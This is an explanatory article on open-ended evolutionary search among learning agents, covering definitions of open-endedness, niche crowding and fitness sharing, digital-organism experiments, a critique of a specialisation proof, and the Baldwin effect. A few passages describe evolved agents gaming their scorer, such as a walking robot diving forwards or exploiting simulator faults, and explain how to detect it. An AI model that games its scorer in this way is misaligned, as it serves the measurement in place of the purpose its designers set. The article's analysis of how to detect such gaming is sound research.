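# Open-Ended Evolutionary Search Among Learning Agents: Specialisation, Reusable Abstractions and Gaming

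## What is open-ended evolutionary search among learning agents?

Open-ended evolutionary search is a method of producing computer programs by having a population of them vary, compete and reproduce, with no final goal at which the process stops. The programs are often learning agents, which act in an environment such as a game, a simulated world or a set of coding tasks, and change their behaviour through their own experience. The method is modelled on biological evolution, a single process that has turned simple cells into forests, birds and human brains over billions of years and is still going. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial systems, have tried to start something similar on computers since the 1950s, under the name "open-ended evolution". *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020)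 uses "open-ended search" for a wider family that includes both systems that evolve and systems that improve by gradient descent (the small step-by-step corrections by which neural networks usually learn).

Evolutionary search among learning agents has four parts. The population is the set of agents that exist at one time. Inherited variation means that offspring resemble their parents but not exactly, because copying introduces changes. Selection means that some agents leave more copies, or escape removal more often, than others. Learning is how an agent adjusts to what it meets during its lifetime. *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, 2025) treats evolution and lifetime learning as adaptation at separate scales. In the simplest design, an agent's learning is lost when it dies and its offspring start from the inherited settings, though some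 designs also copy what the parent learned.

### One generation

Suppose a designer wants a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. The population is 100 neural networks, each of them a list of a few thousand numbers that turn the robot's sensor readings into joint movements. The most common kind of evolutionary algorithm, according to Watchmaker's *The Power of Evolution*, an introductory guide, is the generational genetic algorithm. One generation of it could run like this:

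1. Each network controls the robot for several trials of 30 seconds. A network that can learn adjusts its own numbers between falls.
2. The scorer, which is the test or rule that the designer has chosen, records how far the robot travelled in the last trial.
3. The algorithm ranks the networks, keeps the best 20 as parents and deletes the other 80.
4. Each parent leaves five offspring. An offspring inherits its parent's numbers with small random changes to some of them (mutation). Many algorithms also mix the numbers of two parents.
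5. The 100 offspring replace the old population, and the loop starts again.

Nobody has to know how walking works. The designer supplies the score, and the loop does the rest by accumulating small advantages, which add up faster than one might guess. Take two variants, A and B, that start with equal shares of a large population, and let A leave 1.2 times as many copies as B in every generation. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. If $p_n$ is A's share after $n$ generations and $w$ is the ratio of copies,

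$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, w^n .$$

Here the starting odds are 1 and $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, so after ten generations the odds are about 6.2 to 1 and A's share is about 86%. After 26 generations it is above 99%. Had A started as one agent in a thousand, it would have needed 38 generations to reach half the population. (That is the average course. A lone newcomer can also die out by bad luck: if the number of copies an agent leaves varies at random around a mean of 1.2, following a Poisson distribution, the newcomer's line disappears about two times in three.)

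The formula does not depend on why A leaves more copies. A may be the better walker, it may throw itself forwards at the end of the trial and land further down the track, or it may exploit a fault in the simulator that adds distance without any walking. In each case $w$ is 1.2 and A's share after ten generations is 86%, so a designer who looks only at shares and scores cannot tell the cases apart.

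### Where fitness comes from

Fitness here means the number of copies an agent leaves relative to the others, regardless of what the designer wanted. Systems differ in what determines that number.

In the walking example, a fixed test decides which agents are copied. Twelve metres means the same thing in generation 1 and generation 1,000, so the scores show progress directly. But progress on a fixed test eventually stops. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observe in *Open-endedness* that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck. Such algorithms also discard useful beginnings. A precursor to wings that does not yet raise the score gives its owner no extra copies, so the next generation is unlikely to contain it.

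Fitness can also depend on rivals. If chess programs earn copies by beating one another, then $w$ depends on who else is in the population, and a program that exploits a popular opening does well only until the others stop playing it. The 86% above holds only as long as the 1.2 does. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it also occurs in living populations. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a workshop in York, cite a long-running laboratory experiment with *E. coli* in which several populations show it. In one of them, the cause was specialisation combined with cross-feeding, where one type of bacterium lives on what another releases. When programs are scored against their rivals, the scores lose their fixed meaning. A program that wins half its games could be a master or a beginner, depending on how well its contemporaries play.

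Some worlds have no scorer, and fitness comes from survival alone. Hamon describes a large grid on which resources grow and spread, with many agents, each controlled by an evolving neural network. An agent that keeps itself fed long enough reproduces on the spot when its internal physiology allows, and neither the world nor the population ever resets. The populations developed collective ways of foraging that did not exhaust the food, although no rule rewarded restraint. Because there is no score, researchers can find out what has evolved only by studying the agents' behaviour.

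These sources of fitness often mix. Agents selected only by survival still compete for food, and a designer can combine a fixed test with a tournament.

### What counts as open-ended

Open-endedness still has no agreed definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) roughly defines it as the ability to keep producing "novelty and/or complexity". Researchers disagree about whether the definition should require complexity. Some require that the most complex organism keeps getting more complex. Alastair Channon, who built an artificial world called Geb, objected at the York workshop that including complexity in the definition makes it impossible to ask whether open-ended evolution *causes* complexity. The workshop concluded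 that there is more than one interesting kind of open-endedness and that people should specify which they mean.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman use the term more ambitiously. In their article with Soros, an open-ended process keeps inventing things of increasing novelty and complexity, as evolution on Earth has, and systems can be open-ended to different degrees. Variety alone is not enough. Stanley and Lehman had earlier devised novelty search, an algorithm that selects agents for behaving differently from their predecessors, regardless of how well they perform. In a maze, it finds new routes until it has been everywhere, after which it can add only increasingly jittery paths, which Stanley and colleagues don't consider interesting. At the highest degree of open-endedness, they argue, the process has to produce new problems along with new solutions. Trees, for example, solved the problem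 of surviving on land and created an opportunity for giraffes. Frans, in notes on a workshop about open-endedness, reduces this to repeatedly solving a task and generating a new one. Each new task must differ enough from the last that there is something to learn from it, but not so much that no agent can solve it.

Under this usage, what counts as an invention is a matter of judgement. Gears on a bicycle are a clever innovation only if there are hills and somebody wants to climb them, and Stanley and colleagues accept that a foolproof objective measure may be unattainable. One attempt at an objective measure supports their caution. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", which track how long evolved components persist as a sign of how useful they are. Geb met the test's highest standard. Yet people who watched worlds like it saw creatures learn to chase one another or grow faster,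 and little else.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to pin the idea down. A system puts out a sequence of artefacts, which could be designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes later. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artefact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold. One is novelty:

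$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] .$$

In words, however much the observer has seen, and whichever later artefact one picks, a still less predictable one is on its way. The other is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] .$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes a given artefact easier to predict. Both novelty and learnability are needed. A television that shows uniform random noise fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution and after that no picture is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

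The choice of observer and error measure is a matter of judgement. An oracle that already knows perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, if it looked only at AlphaZero's results against the oracle's own play. An average human player would find plenty that was new, until the program's style became too strange to learn from. Any feature the error measure ignores is, by definition, uninteresting to that observer. Hughes and colleagues answer that the claim that a system is open-ended becomes objective once somebody fixes the observer. This is true, but people who disagree about a system can then disagree about which observer to choose.

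No finite run can establish open-endedness on either account. The novelty condition requires that something more surprising always lies ahead, and a run that stops at step 10,000 cannot show what later steps would have brought. Taylor and colleagues make the general point that finite time is never enough to show that a measure is unbounded. A plateau does not disprove open-endedness either, since a bigger world or a longer run might have ended it. Researchers can make the narrower claim that a measure kept rising up to a stated time, or that a curve with no ceiling fits the data best, as it does for fitness in the *E. coli* experiment. Hughes and colleagues attach a time horizon for the same reason. They class AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, as open-ended with a horizon of about one month, because it stopped producing much novelty after training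 for that long.

A proof of open-endedness has to come from a system's rules, and it can be too easy to obtain. If selection favours longer strings of bits and strings can grow without limit, new adaptive traits will appear forever, but this is trivial. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a stricter definition based on reward, because a stream of novel and learnable behaviours does not show that an agent is getting *better* at anything. For each level of expected reward, the paper computes the least information about the environment that an agent would need to choose actions that earn it, called the bit-equivalent. An environment is open-ended if some agent's rewards can rise so that the bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

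Zhu and Van Roy work this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. An environment with a finite number of actions cannot be open-ended, because identifying the best of $N$ actions takes at most $\log N$ units of information. Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden payoff drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives their total payoff, plus noise. Only about 16% of switches have a positive payoff, so choosing them at random loses on average, but there are always more good switches to find. Zhu and Van Roy's objection seems sound to the extent that one cares about capability. However, their definition requires a reward, which makes it hard to apply to worlds where agents merely survive, and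 so far it covers only bandits.

### Specialisation, abstraction and gaming

We can infer little about what kind of agents a search produces from whether it is open-ended. The terms "specialisation", "reusable abstraction" and "gaming" describe outcomes, and each needs a definition that an experiment could show is not met.

Specialisation is a lasting division of niches or roles among agents, where a niche is a set of tasks or resources from which an agent can gain fitness. Researchers can test for it by scoring every agent on every task to see whether different agents lead on different tasks, then repeating the measurement many generations later. If the same lineages (chains of ancestors and descendants) still lead on the same tasks, the division has lasted, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can also remove one lineage. If the others immediately do its tasks equally well,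 the agents had divided up the work but not the ability to do it.

An abstraction is a part, such as a concept, subroutine, skill or rule, that an agent finds while working on some problems and reuses on others. The natural check is a transfer test, in which one of two otherwise identical agents receives the part and the two are compared on problems that were not used for selection.

Agents can specialise in a field without learning any abstractions about it. Suppose agents earn fitness by answering questions from two fixed lists, one on chemistry and one on law. One agent stores the chemistry answers in a table and another stores the law answers. The division between them is complete and lasts as long as the lists do, and deleting either agent halves the population's score. But neither agent can answer new questions, because each has only memorised the old answers. Abstraction can also occur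 without specialisation, since a good subroutine can spread to every agent in the population and leave no specialists.

Gaming is gaining fitness in a way that does not serve the purpose the selection was set up for. Detecting it requires a second measure of that purpose that selection never uses. For the robot that dives across the line, this might be whether it is still upright and moving after a minute. If distance rises over the generations while the second measure stays flat, the population is gaming the scorer. The designer should state the purpose before the run, because someone who wanted only to move a weight a few metres could fairly call the dive a success. The term does not apply where no one had a purpose, as in a world where selection is by survival alone.

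The transfer test cannot replace that second measure. A dive gains distance on sand and slopes as well as on flat ground, so it will pass as a reusable skill if the new problems use the same scorer. The definitions of open-endedness don't exclude gaming either. A population that kept inventing ways to exploit its scorer, each building on the last, could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition. If each new trick took more information about the scorer to find, the population could also meet Zhu and Van Roy's.

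## Why does competition make similar learners specialise?

Learners that start out identical can end up in different niches because the return from a niche falls as more of them use it. Because of this effect, called crowding, a learner can gain by doing what few others do, even if the others could do it just as well.

Take 100 learners and two niches. Niche A is worth 600 points a round and niche B is worth 400, and the learners in a niche split its points equally. With 50 learners in each, those in A earn 12 and those in B earn 8, so learners drift from B to A. With 70 in A and 30 in B, they earn about 8.6 and 13.3, and the drift reverses. It stops when

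$$\frac{600}{n_A} = \frac{400}{n_B}, \qquad n_A + n_B = 100,$$

which gives 60 learners in A and 40 in B, each earning 10. From there nobody gains by moving. A learner that left A would be the 41st in B and earn 9.76, and one that left B would be the 61st in A and earn 9.84. The population reaches the same split whether individual learners move or the better-paid ones simply leave more copies.

Now suppose a generalist works in both niches at rate $g$, while a specialist works in one niche at rate 1. Workers share each niche's points in proportion to the work they do. While generalists are rare, they barely change how crowded each niche is, so each earns about $10g$ in A and $10g$ in B, or $20g$ in total. Each specialist earns 10, so generalists invade only if $g$ exceeds one half.

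A learner that splits its day between two jobs and loses nothing by switching gets a value of one half. A lower value means that generality hurts performance, perhaps because the learner forgets one job while doing the other, and a higher value means that generality helps, perhaps because the same skill serves both jobs.

Some specialists can survive a successful invasion by generalists. In a population of generalists, a lone specialist in A earns about $6/g$, which is more than the generalists' 10 when $g$ is below 0.6. At $g = 0.55$, the population settles at about 89 generalists and 11 specialists in A, with none left in B. When $g$ is above 0.6, only generalists remain.

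### Competitive exclusion and fitness sharing

In ecology, the related principle of competitive exclusion is that two species with identical niches cannot stably coexist. Suppose two types both live in niche A, and one collects 1.2 times as many points per head as the other. That ratio stays at 1.2 however crowded A becomes, so the weaker type dies out. If the two types live in different niches, the ratio of their earnings moves towards 1 as the crowds adjust, and both survive. The principle allows 60 equally good learners to share niche A, and it does not guarantee that the losing type finds another niche.

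Designers of genetic algorithms imitate crowding on purpose, because an ordinary genetic algorithm converges on a single solution even when a problem has several good ones. Their best-known method is fitness sharing, which John Holland introduced and Goldberg and Richardson improved. As Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, explain, the algorithm divides each individual's score $f_i$ by a niche count $m_i$, which is roughly the number of individuals similar to it:

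$$f_i' = \frac{f_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \sum_j \text{sh}(d_{ij}), \qquad \text{sh}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - d/\sigma & \text{if } d < \sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between individuals $i$ and $j$. An exact copy adds 1 to the count, and an individual further away than the niche radius $\sigma$ adds nothing. One of Sareni and Krähenbühl's test problems has five peaks with heights from 1.0 down to 0.25. By the same arithmetic that gave 60 and 40 above, if 100 individuals spread out until each receives the same score, about 29 sit on the tallest peak and 7 on the lowest.

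Chance can undo this. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared three ways of selecting parents, with mutation switched off so that the population could not recover a lost peak. With only 30 individuals and 30 generations, two of the three methods failed to keep all the peaks. In a population that small, the lowest peak supports about two individuals, and chance can easily eliminate both.

The main flaw of fitness sharing is that the designer has to choose $\sigma$ without knowing how far apart the peaks are. In effect the designer decides what counts as the same niche. A variant called clearing keeps that flaw but replaces sharing with a contest, in which only the best members of a niche keep their score and the rest get zero. (Other algorithms preserve variety by rule, with an archive that stores good solutions of each kind.)

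### Digital organisms

If the agents use up real resources, no designer has to define similarity. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) tested whether evolution would then divide the organisms into niches by itself. Their digital organisms were self-replicating programs that mutated and competed but did not learn. Each had a genome of 100 instructions, with an average of half a mutation per copy. An organism gained energy, and so reproduced faster, by performing any of nine logic functions. Each function used its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and was depleted by use. The population stayed at 3,000, in a well-mixed world with no territories or predators, and every run began with a simple ancestor that could perform none of the functions.

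Chow and colleagues varied the inflow of resources over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each setting. They counted a cluster of organisms separated by few steps of descent as one species, regardless of which resources the organisms used. Species were most numerous at intermediate inflow, and no run ended with more than six. In one community of six, each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did, but the specialisation was partial. One species lived on a single resource, while another used five and dominated two of them. When the researchers introduced a species in small numbers, it grew back towards its equilibrium abundance, as expected if rarity is an advantage.

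At very low resource inflow, the reward for a function was too small to make performing it worthwhile, and the organisms lived on the basal energy that their ancestor had used. At the highest inflow, 3,000 organisms could not noticeably deplete the supply, so crowding disappeared. A single species that performed only the simplest functions and replicated fastest took over. All nine resources were still available, so having several niches was not enough to sustain several species.

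The number of species in the communities levelled off over time. Occasionally a newcomer displaced two species at once, but the number often recovered afterwards.

In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) evolved groups of digital organisms and imposed a delay on organisms that switched between tasks. Such a delay lowers $g$. Suppose a task takes 10 time steps and a switch takes 5. An organism that alternates between two tasks finishes one of each every 30 steps, while a specialist finishes three of its own, so $g$ is one third. With no delay, $g$ is one half and the generalist does as well as the specialists.

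Goldsby and colleagues found that groups increasingly evolved a division of labour as the penalty for switching tasks rose. The organisms coordinated their roles by communicating, arranging themselves in space and passing along partly finished work. When the penalty was high, individuals in many cases could no longer perform the tasks outside their group, so the organisms had divided up the ability to do the work as well as the work itself. However, specialisation here made the whole group more efficient, so the experiment is better evidence for the disadvantage of generality than for the effect of crowding.

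Without a penalty for switching tasks, a population can divide its effort correctly and still contain no specialists. In the simulations of *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, colonies did best when they put three quarters of their work into one task and a quarter into another. Evolved neural networks controlled the workers, which could switch tasks without penalty. The colonies reached the ideal 75%, but in 19 of 20 simulations the workers in every colony switched tasks more often than chance would predict. The same could happen in the two-niche example. If 100 learners each spend 60% of their time in A and the rest in B, they crowd the niches exactly as much as 60 specialists in A and 40 in B, so measuring the effort in each niche would not distinguish the two populations.

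### Does competition alone suffice?

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, claims that it does, and that learners can specialise during a single run with no reproduction at all. Li's algorithm, NichePopulation, has eight learners that make predictions in an environment with several regimes. A cryptocurrency market, for instance, can be rising, falling, moving sideways or volatile. A run lasts 500 rounds, and each round has four steps:

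1. The environment draws a regime, and all eight learners face it.
2. Each learner picks one of five prediction methods. It does so by Thompson sampling, which means that it draws a random guess at each method's quality from its current beliefs about that regime and takes the method with the highest guess.
3. The learner with the highest reward wins the round.
4. Only the winner updates. It raises its belief in the method it used and increases its "affinity" for the current regime.

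The affinities of a learner form a list $\alpha$ with one number per regime, all equal at the start and always adding up to 1. After a win in regime $r$, the learner adds $0.1(1-\alpha_r)$ to $\alpha_r$ and rescales the list. Li then measures specialisation by

$$\text{SI}(\alpha) = 1 - \frac{H(\alpha)}{\log R}, \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_r \alpha_r \log \alpha_r ,$$

where $R$ is the number of regimes and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the affinities are spread. The index is 0 for equal affinities and 1 when a single regime has all the weight. A learner with affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 scores 0.52.

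There is also an optional niche bonus. In the regime where a learner has its highest affinity, the algorithm multiplies its reward by $1+\lambda\alpha_r$.

Li ran the algorithm on data about cryptocurrencies, commodities, weather, sunlight, traffic and air quality. The headline result, a mean index of 0.747 against 0.127 for learners that choose methods at random, comes from runs with a bonus of $\lambda = 0.3$. With no bonus, the mean is 0.329. Li describes the index as above 0.30 in every domain without the bonus, but sunlight scores 0.256 and traffic 0.294. All six scores still exceed the random baseline, so there is an effect without the bonus, but the bonus accounts for more than half of the headline number.

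#### An error in the proof

Li's first proposition states that when learners outnumber regimes, no Nash equilibrium contains two learners with identical affinities. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the proof, each of the $k_r$ learners in regime $r$ receives $V_r/k_r$, where $V_r$ is the regime's value, minus a cost. One learner then moves to a less crowded regime $r'$, where the proof assigns it $V_{r'}/(k_{r'}-1)$. The denominator should be $k_{r'}+1$, because the move adds a learner to those sharing the value of $r'$.

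The slip leads to a false proposition. Suppose there are two regimes, each worth $V$, with two learners in one and a third learner in the other. The two that share earn $V/2$ each, and either would still earn $V/2$ if it joined the third. If the third moved instead, its earnings would drop from $V$ to $V/3$. No learner can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium with two identical learners, which the proposition says cannot exist. (Li's formula would divide $V$ by zero for the mover.) The 60 and 40 split is another counterexample. The proposition would also rule out the outcome that the algorithm is supposed to produce, because if eight learners specialise completely in four regimes, at least two must be alike.

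With the sign corrected, and costs equal across regimes, a move pays only if

$$\frac{V_{r'}}{k_{r'}+1} > \frac{V_r}{k_r}.$$

For regimes of equal value, this requires the two crowds to differ by at least two learners. A population of specialists crowded into one regime is therefore unstable, and its members spread out until no two crowds differ by more than one. This is a sound argument for why competition spreads specialists across niches, though several specialists can still share a niche. It does not cover generalists, because every learner in the proof occupies one regime at a time.

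Li also calls winner-take-all competition a structural necessity, arguing that softer competition would let learners hedge across niches. But the corrected argument uses only the average payoff $V/k$, which equal sharing would also give. Li did not test softer competition.

#### What the index measures

In NichePopulation, the environment chooses the regime, and all eight learners compete in it. Each learner keeps separate beliefs for each regime, so learning about rising markets does not make it worse in falling ones. In principle, one learner could become the best in all four regimes. The proof describes a learner leaving a crowded niche for an emptier one, but this algorithm does not work that way.

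Without the bonus, $\alpha$ doesn't affect which method a learner picks or who wins. It only records the regimes in which the learner has won, with more weight on recent wins. The record may still reflect real skill. An early winner in rising markets learns which method works there, so it is more likely to win there again, though luck decides who gets the head start. But the index cannot separate skill from luck or from how often each regime occurs. It also doesn't detect a division of labour, since eight learners that all won only in rising markets would each score 1. Li concedes this last point when discussing single-regime environments.

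The bonus makes the index even harder to interpret, because it rewards the quantity that the index measures. At $\lambda = 0.3$, a learner with an affinity of 0.8 earns 24% more in its favourite regime. In Li's worked example, where good methods earn about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, that is an extra 0.22, which can easily decide a round between equally skilled learners.

Li does report some measures of behaviour. The learners in a population together use 87% of the available methods, and the population predicts 26.5% better than one in which every learner uses the single best method. A population could achieve both figures without a division of labour. In the cryptocurrency example, only two of the five methods are best in any regime, so a population that uses four of them uses some it doesn't need. If the four regimes are equally common, the best single method averages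 0.625, while one agent that switched to the best method in each regime would average 0.825. That agent would gain 32% on its own, compared with the 41.6% Li reports for the cryptocurrency population. Li lists the lack of a comparison with such an agent as a limitation.

Three standard multi-agent learning algorithms score much lower on the index, averaging about 0.17. This comparison deserves little weight because two of the three have identical scores to three decimal places in all four domains tested, which different algorithms should not produce. A better test would freeze the learners after training and score each one in every regime.

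### When generalists displace specialists

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses a similar form of selection, except that its niches evolve too. An individual pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with a policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) trained on it. Each generation, the system scores every policy on every reward function. A pair survives only if its policy beats random play and no other policy does better on its reward function. A language model called the Planner then uses the scores to choose parents and describe new objectives, and another, the Mutator, writes those objectives as code.

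One of the four test environments is a card game with nine basic actions and no built-in goal. Each of the three runs started with three pairs and lasted 15 generations. The system generated objectives such as laying three cards in ascending order, or placing two matching cards around a different one. In the first run, a policy trained on products and arithmetic progressions outscored four specialists at their own objectives, and all four disappeared. Diversity returned in later generations, with new objectives about primes, odd and even numbers, and divisibility. The second run had a similar but later turnover. In the third, individual specialists lost their places, but there was no broad takeover.

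Crowding cannot explain the recovery, because a policy in Habitats gets the same score however many others are good at the same objective. When a specialist lost, its objective disappeared too, so the generalist's victory removed niches from the population. New niches appeared because the Planner requested them, and its inputs included a measure of the population's diversity.

Bolouri and colleagues also ran a version without the Planner, under the same survival rule. They measured final diversity as the difference between the policies' score profiles, with 0 meaning identical profiles. Averaged over the four environments, it was 0.38 with the Planner and 0.22 without. In the card game the figures were 0.67 and 0.39, but with three runs each and standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.27, the gap could be due to chance. Final diversity also varied with the language model. Over 30 generations of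 the card game, it was 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Diversity in this system seems to depend heavily on what writes the objectives.

The surviving policies helped somewhat on new problems. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card tasks before evolution began, and afterwards trained a controller to select one of 15 frozen policies at each step. After 10,000 episodes of training, the controller won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting ties as half. A controller that selected among policies evolved without the Planner won 53%. After 5,000 episodes, the two controllers' results were almost the same (47% and 48%). The comparison doesn't count the computation used to evolve the policies.

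### The conditions for specialisation

Competition makes similar learners specialise when there are several niches, each niche offers less reward as more learners use it, and generality carries a penalty. Chow and colleagues' richest environments had several niches, but crowding did not reduce the rewards, and one species took over. The simulated colonies whose members could switch tasks without penalty divided their effort correctly without needing specialists.

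The loss needed to keep generalists out depends on the number of niches. If $k$ niches have settled at the same return per head, a rare generalist that works in all of them at $g$ times a specialist's rate earns $kg$ times as much as a specialist, so it invades when $g$ exceeds $1/k$. With ten niches, it needs only more than a tenth of a specialist's rate in each. Specialists can keep it out only if it loses something by spreading its effort. The same holds when a generalist enters a market of specialists. For learning agents, the loss could come from limited memory, limited training time, switching delays, or new skills that overwrite old ones.

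Specialisation may not require an initial trade-off between performance in different environments. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* argues that a population of generalists can become specialists because selection hardly acts on how they perform in environments they rarely meet. Their ability there stagnates while it keeps improving elsewhere. After long enough, no organism is good in both kinds of environment, even though nothing prevents one from being so.

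## What does learning within a lifetime add to selection across generations?

Learning can help selection reach designs it would otherwise almost never find, because learning rewards agents for being born close to a good design. It can also slow selection by letting agents born with worse designs catch up. Both effects occur even if agents pass nothing they learn to their offspring.

Biologists call the first one the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Agents that can learn a useful trait leave more copies than agents that can't. Among the learners, those born with more of the trait acquire it sooner and leave even more copies. Over many generations the trait can become inborn, as if offspring had inherited what their parents learned, although learning never changes the genes.

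### A needle in a haystack

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated the effect with organisms that have 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a neural network. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about 1.05 million) combinations of connections is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection alone cannot favour organisms that are closer to the useful combination.

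Each gene comes in three forms, or alleles: right, wrong and learnable. A learnable gene leaves a switch for the organism to set. The organism sets its switches at random on every trial until it finds the one good combination, which it then keeps. Its offspring inherit the learnable genes but not the settings. Mills and Watson's *Genetic Assimilation and Canalisation in The Baldwin Effect* describes a population of 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials in its lifetime, whose alleles start out a quarter right, a quarter wrong and half learnable. Organisms become parents in proportion to their scores, and each offspring combines the first part of one parent's genes with the rest of another's.

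Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, write the score of an organism that succeeds on trial $g$ as

$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right).$$

An organism that never succeeds scores 1, and one born with all 20 right alleles scores 20.

A single wrong allele makes success impossible. A random genotype avoids them all with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so the first generation contains about three organisms that have any chance. If one of these has $k$ learnable genes, each trial succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$, and its chance of succeeding at least once is $1-(1-2^{-k})^{1000}$. The average scores follow from the formula:

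| Learnable genes (the rest right) | Chance of success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.11 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | born with it | 20 |

Without learning, only the last row would score more than 1. With learning, scores rise gradually, so selection can favour partial progress. An organism with nine learnable genes scores 1.48 times as much as one with ten, enough to double its line's odds in under two generations.

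Selection becomes very weak near the highest score. Replacing the last learnable allele with a correct one raises the score by only 0.2%, and at that rate the ratio of correct to learnable alleles takes about 360 generations to double. In a population of 1,000, chance can easily outweigh such a small advantage. Hinton and Nowlan noticed this weak pressure in their simulation, where the wrong alleles soon vanished but many learnable ones remained.

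For this reason, Fontanari and Santos argue that the 1987 paper showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, an unsurprising result. To see whether the learned trait would become inborn, they ran the same model until all the organisms were genetically identical. There was no mutation, so an allele that died out could not return. All 20 right alleles took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at about 9 in 100 million, extrapolating from easier starting conditions. So the Baldwin effect does occur in this model and is very large, but in five of six runs at least one gene was still learnable or wrong at the end.

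How much effort learning saves depends on how much each trial takes. The first generation makes about a million trials, nearly as many as there are combinations. A program that guessed at random a million times would have a 61% chance of finding the good combination. The learners have about a 43% chance, because nearly all of them carry a wrong allele and so cannot find it. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial takes an animal far less effort than producing a new animal would. In a simulator, a trial may take as much computation as scoring a new agent, and then the argument fails for random guessing. Hinton and Nowlan chose random guessing for simplicity, and expected a learner that improves step by step to strengthen the effect.

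The organisms in the 1987 model also have to recognise the good combination when they find it. Mills and Watson removed this assumption. Their organisms had only right and wrong alleles, and in every trial some of their traits varied at random. An organism's score was its average over all trials, so it never had to notice or remember a success. In the run they describe, the good combination took over after about 60 generations, while populations without the variation needed more than 1,600 on average to find it. The organisms remained as variable as before, so a trait can become inborn without any loss of flexibility. (The good combination was worth 1,000 times as much as the others here, compared with 20 times in the original.)

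### When learning hides inherited differences

Suppose one agent is born able to score 4 points and another 5. Without learning, the second agent leaves 1.25 times as many copies as the first, and its line grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about 31 generations. If learning adds 10 points to both, they score 14 and 15, the ratio falls to 1.07, and the same growth takes about 100 generations. Researchers call this slowdown the hiding effect. But if learning raises the scores to 8 and 12, the same growth takes only 17 generations.

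Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, turn this into a general rule. Let $f(x)$ be the fitness of an agent with inborn quality $x$ if it does not learn, and $f_l(x)$ its fitness if it does. The gain from learning is

$$g(x) = \frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)} .$$

Learning speeds up evolution if the gain from learning rises with inborn quality, slows it if the gain falls, and makes no difference if the gain is constant. The proof assumes that agents leave copies in proportion to fitness and that fitness rises towards the optimum without dips across the range of the population.

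Paenke and colleagues illustrate the hiding effect with Papaj's model of insects adapting to a single host plant. An insect's response to the plant starts at an inborn value between 0 and 1 and moves towards the ideal value of 1 as the insect learns. Without learning, an insect born at 0.8 is 2.67 times as fit as one born at 0.2. With 100 learning trials at the rate they use as an example, it is only 1.02 times as fit, because both insects spend most of their lives close to the ideal.

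Hinton and Nowlan's model contains both effects. An organism with ten learnable genes may run out of trials before it finds the solution, so each extra correct allele matters a great deal, whereas an organism with two succeeds almost at once and gains little from another. More generally, the Baldwin effect dominates when partial solutions are worthless and only agents born close to the full solution can learn the rest in time. The hiding effect dominates when partial solutions already improve fitness and nearly all agents can learn the rest quickly and with little effort.

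A trait can be less likely to become inborn when organisms are better at learning it. Fontanari and Santos found that the right alleles were most likely to take over when organisms had about 256 trials, rather than 1,000. With 256 trials, the last learnable gene lowers an organism's score by about 0.75%, nearly four times as much as with 1,000. When organisms could inherit different numbers of trials, selection among individuals did not settle on 256.

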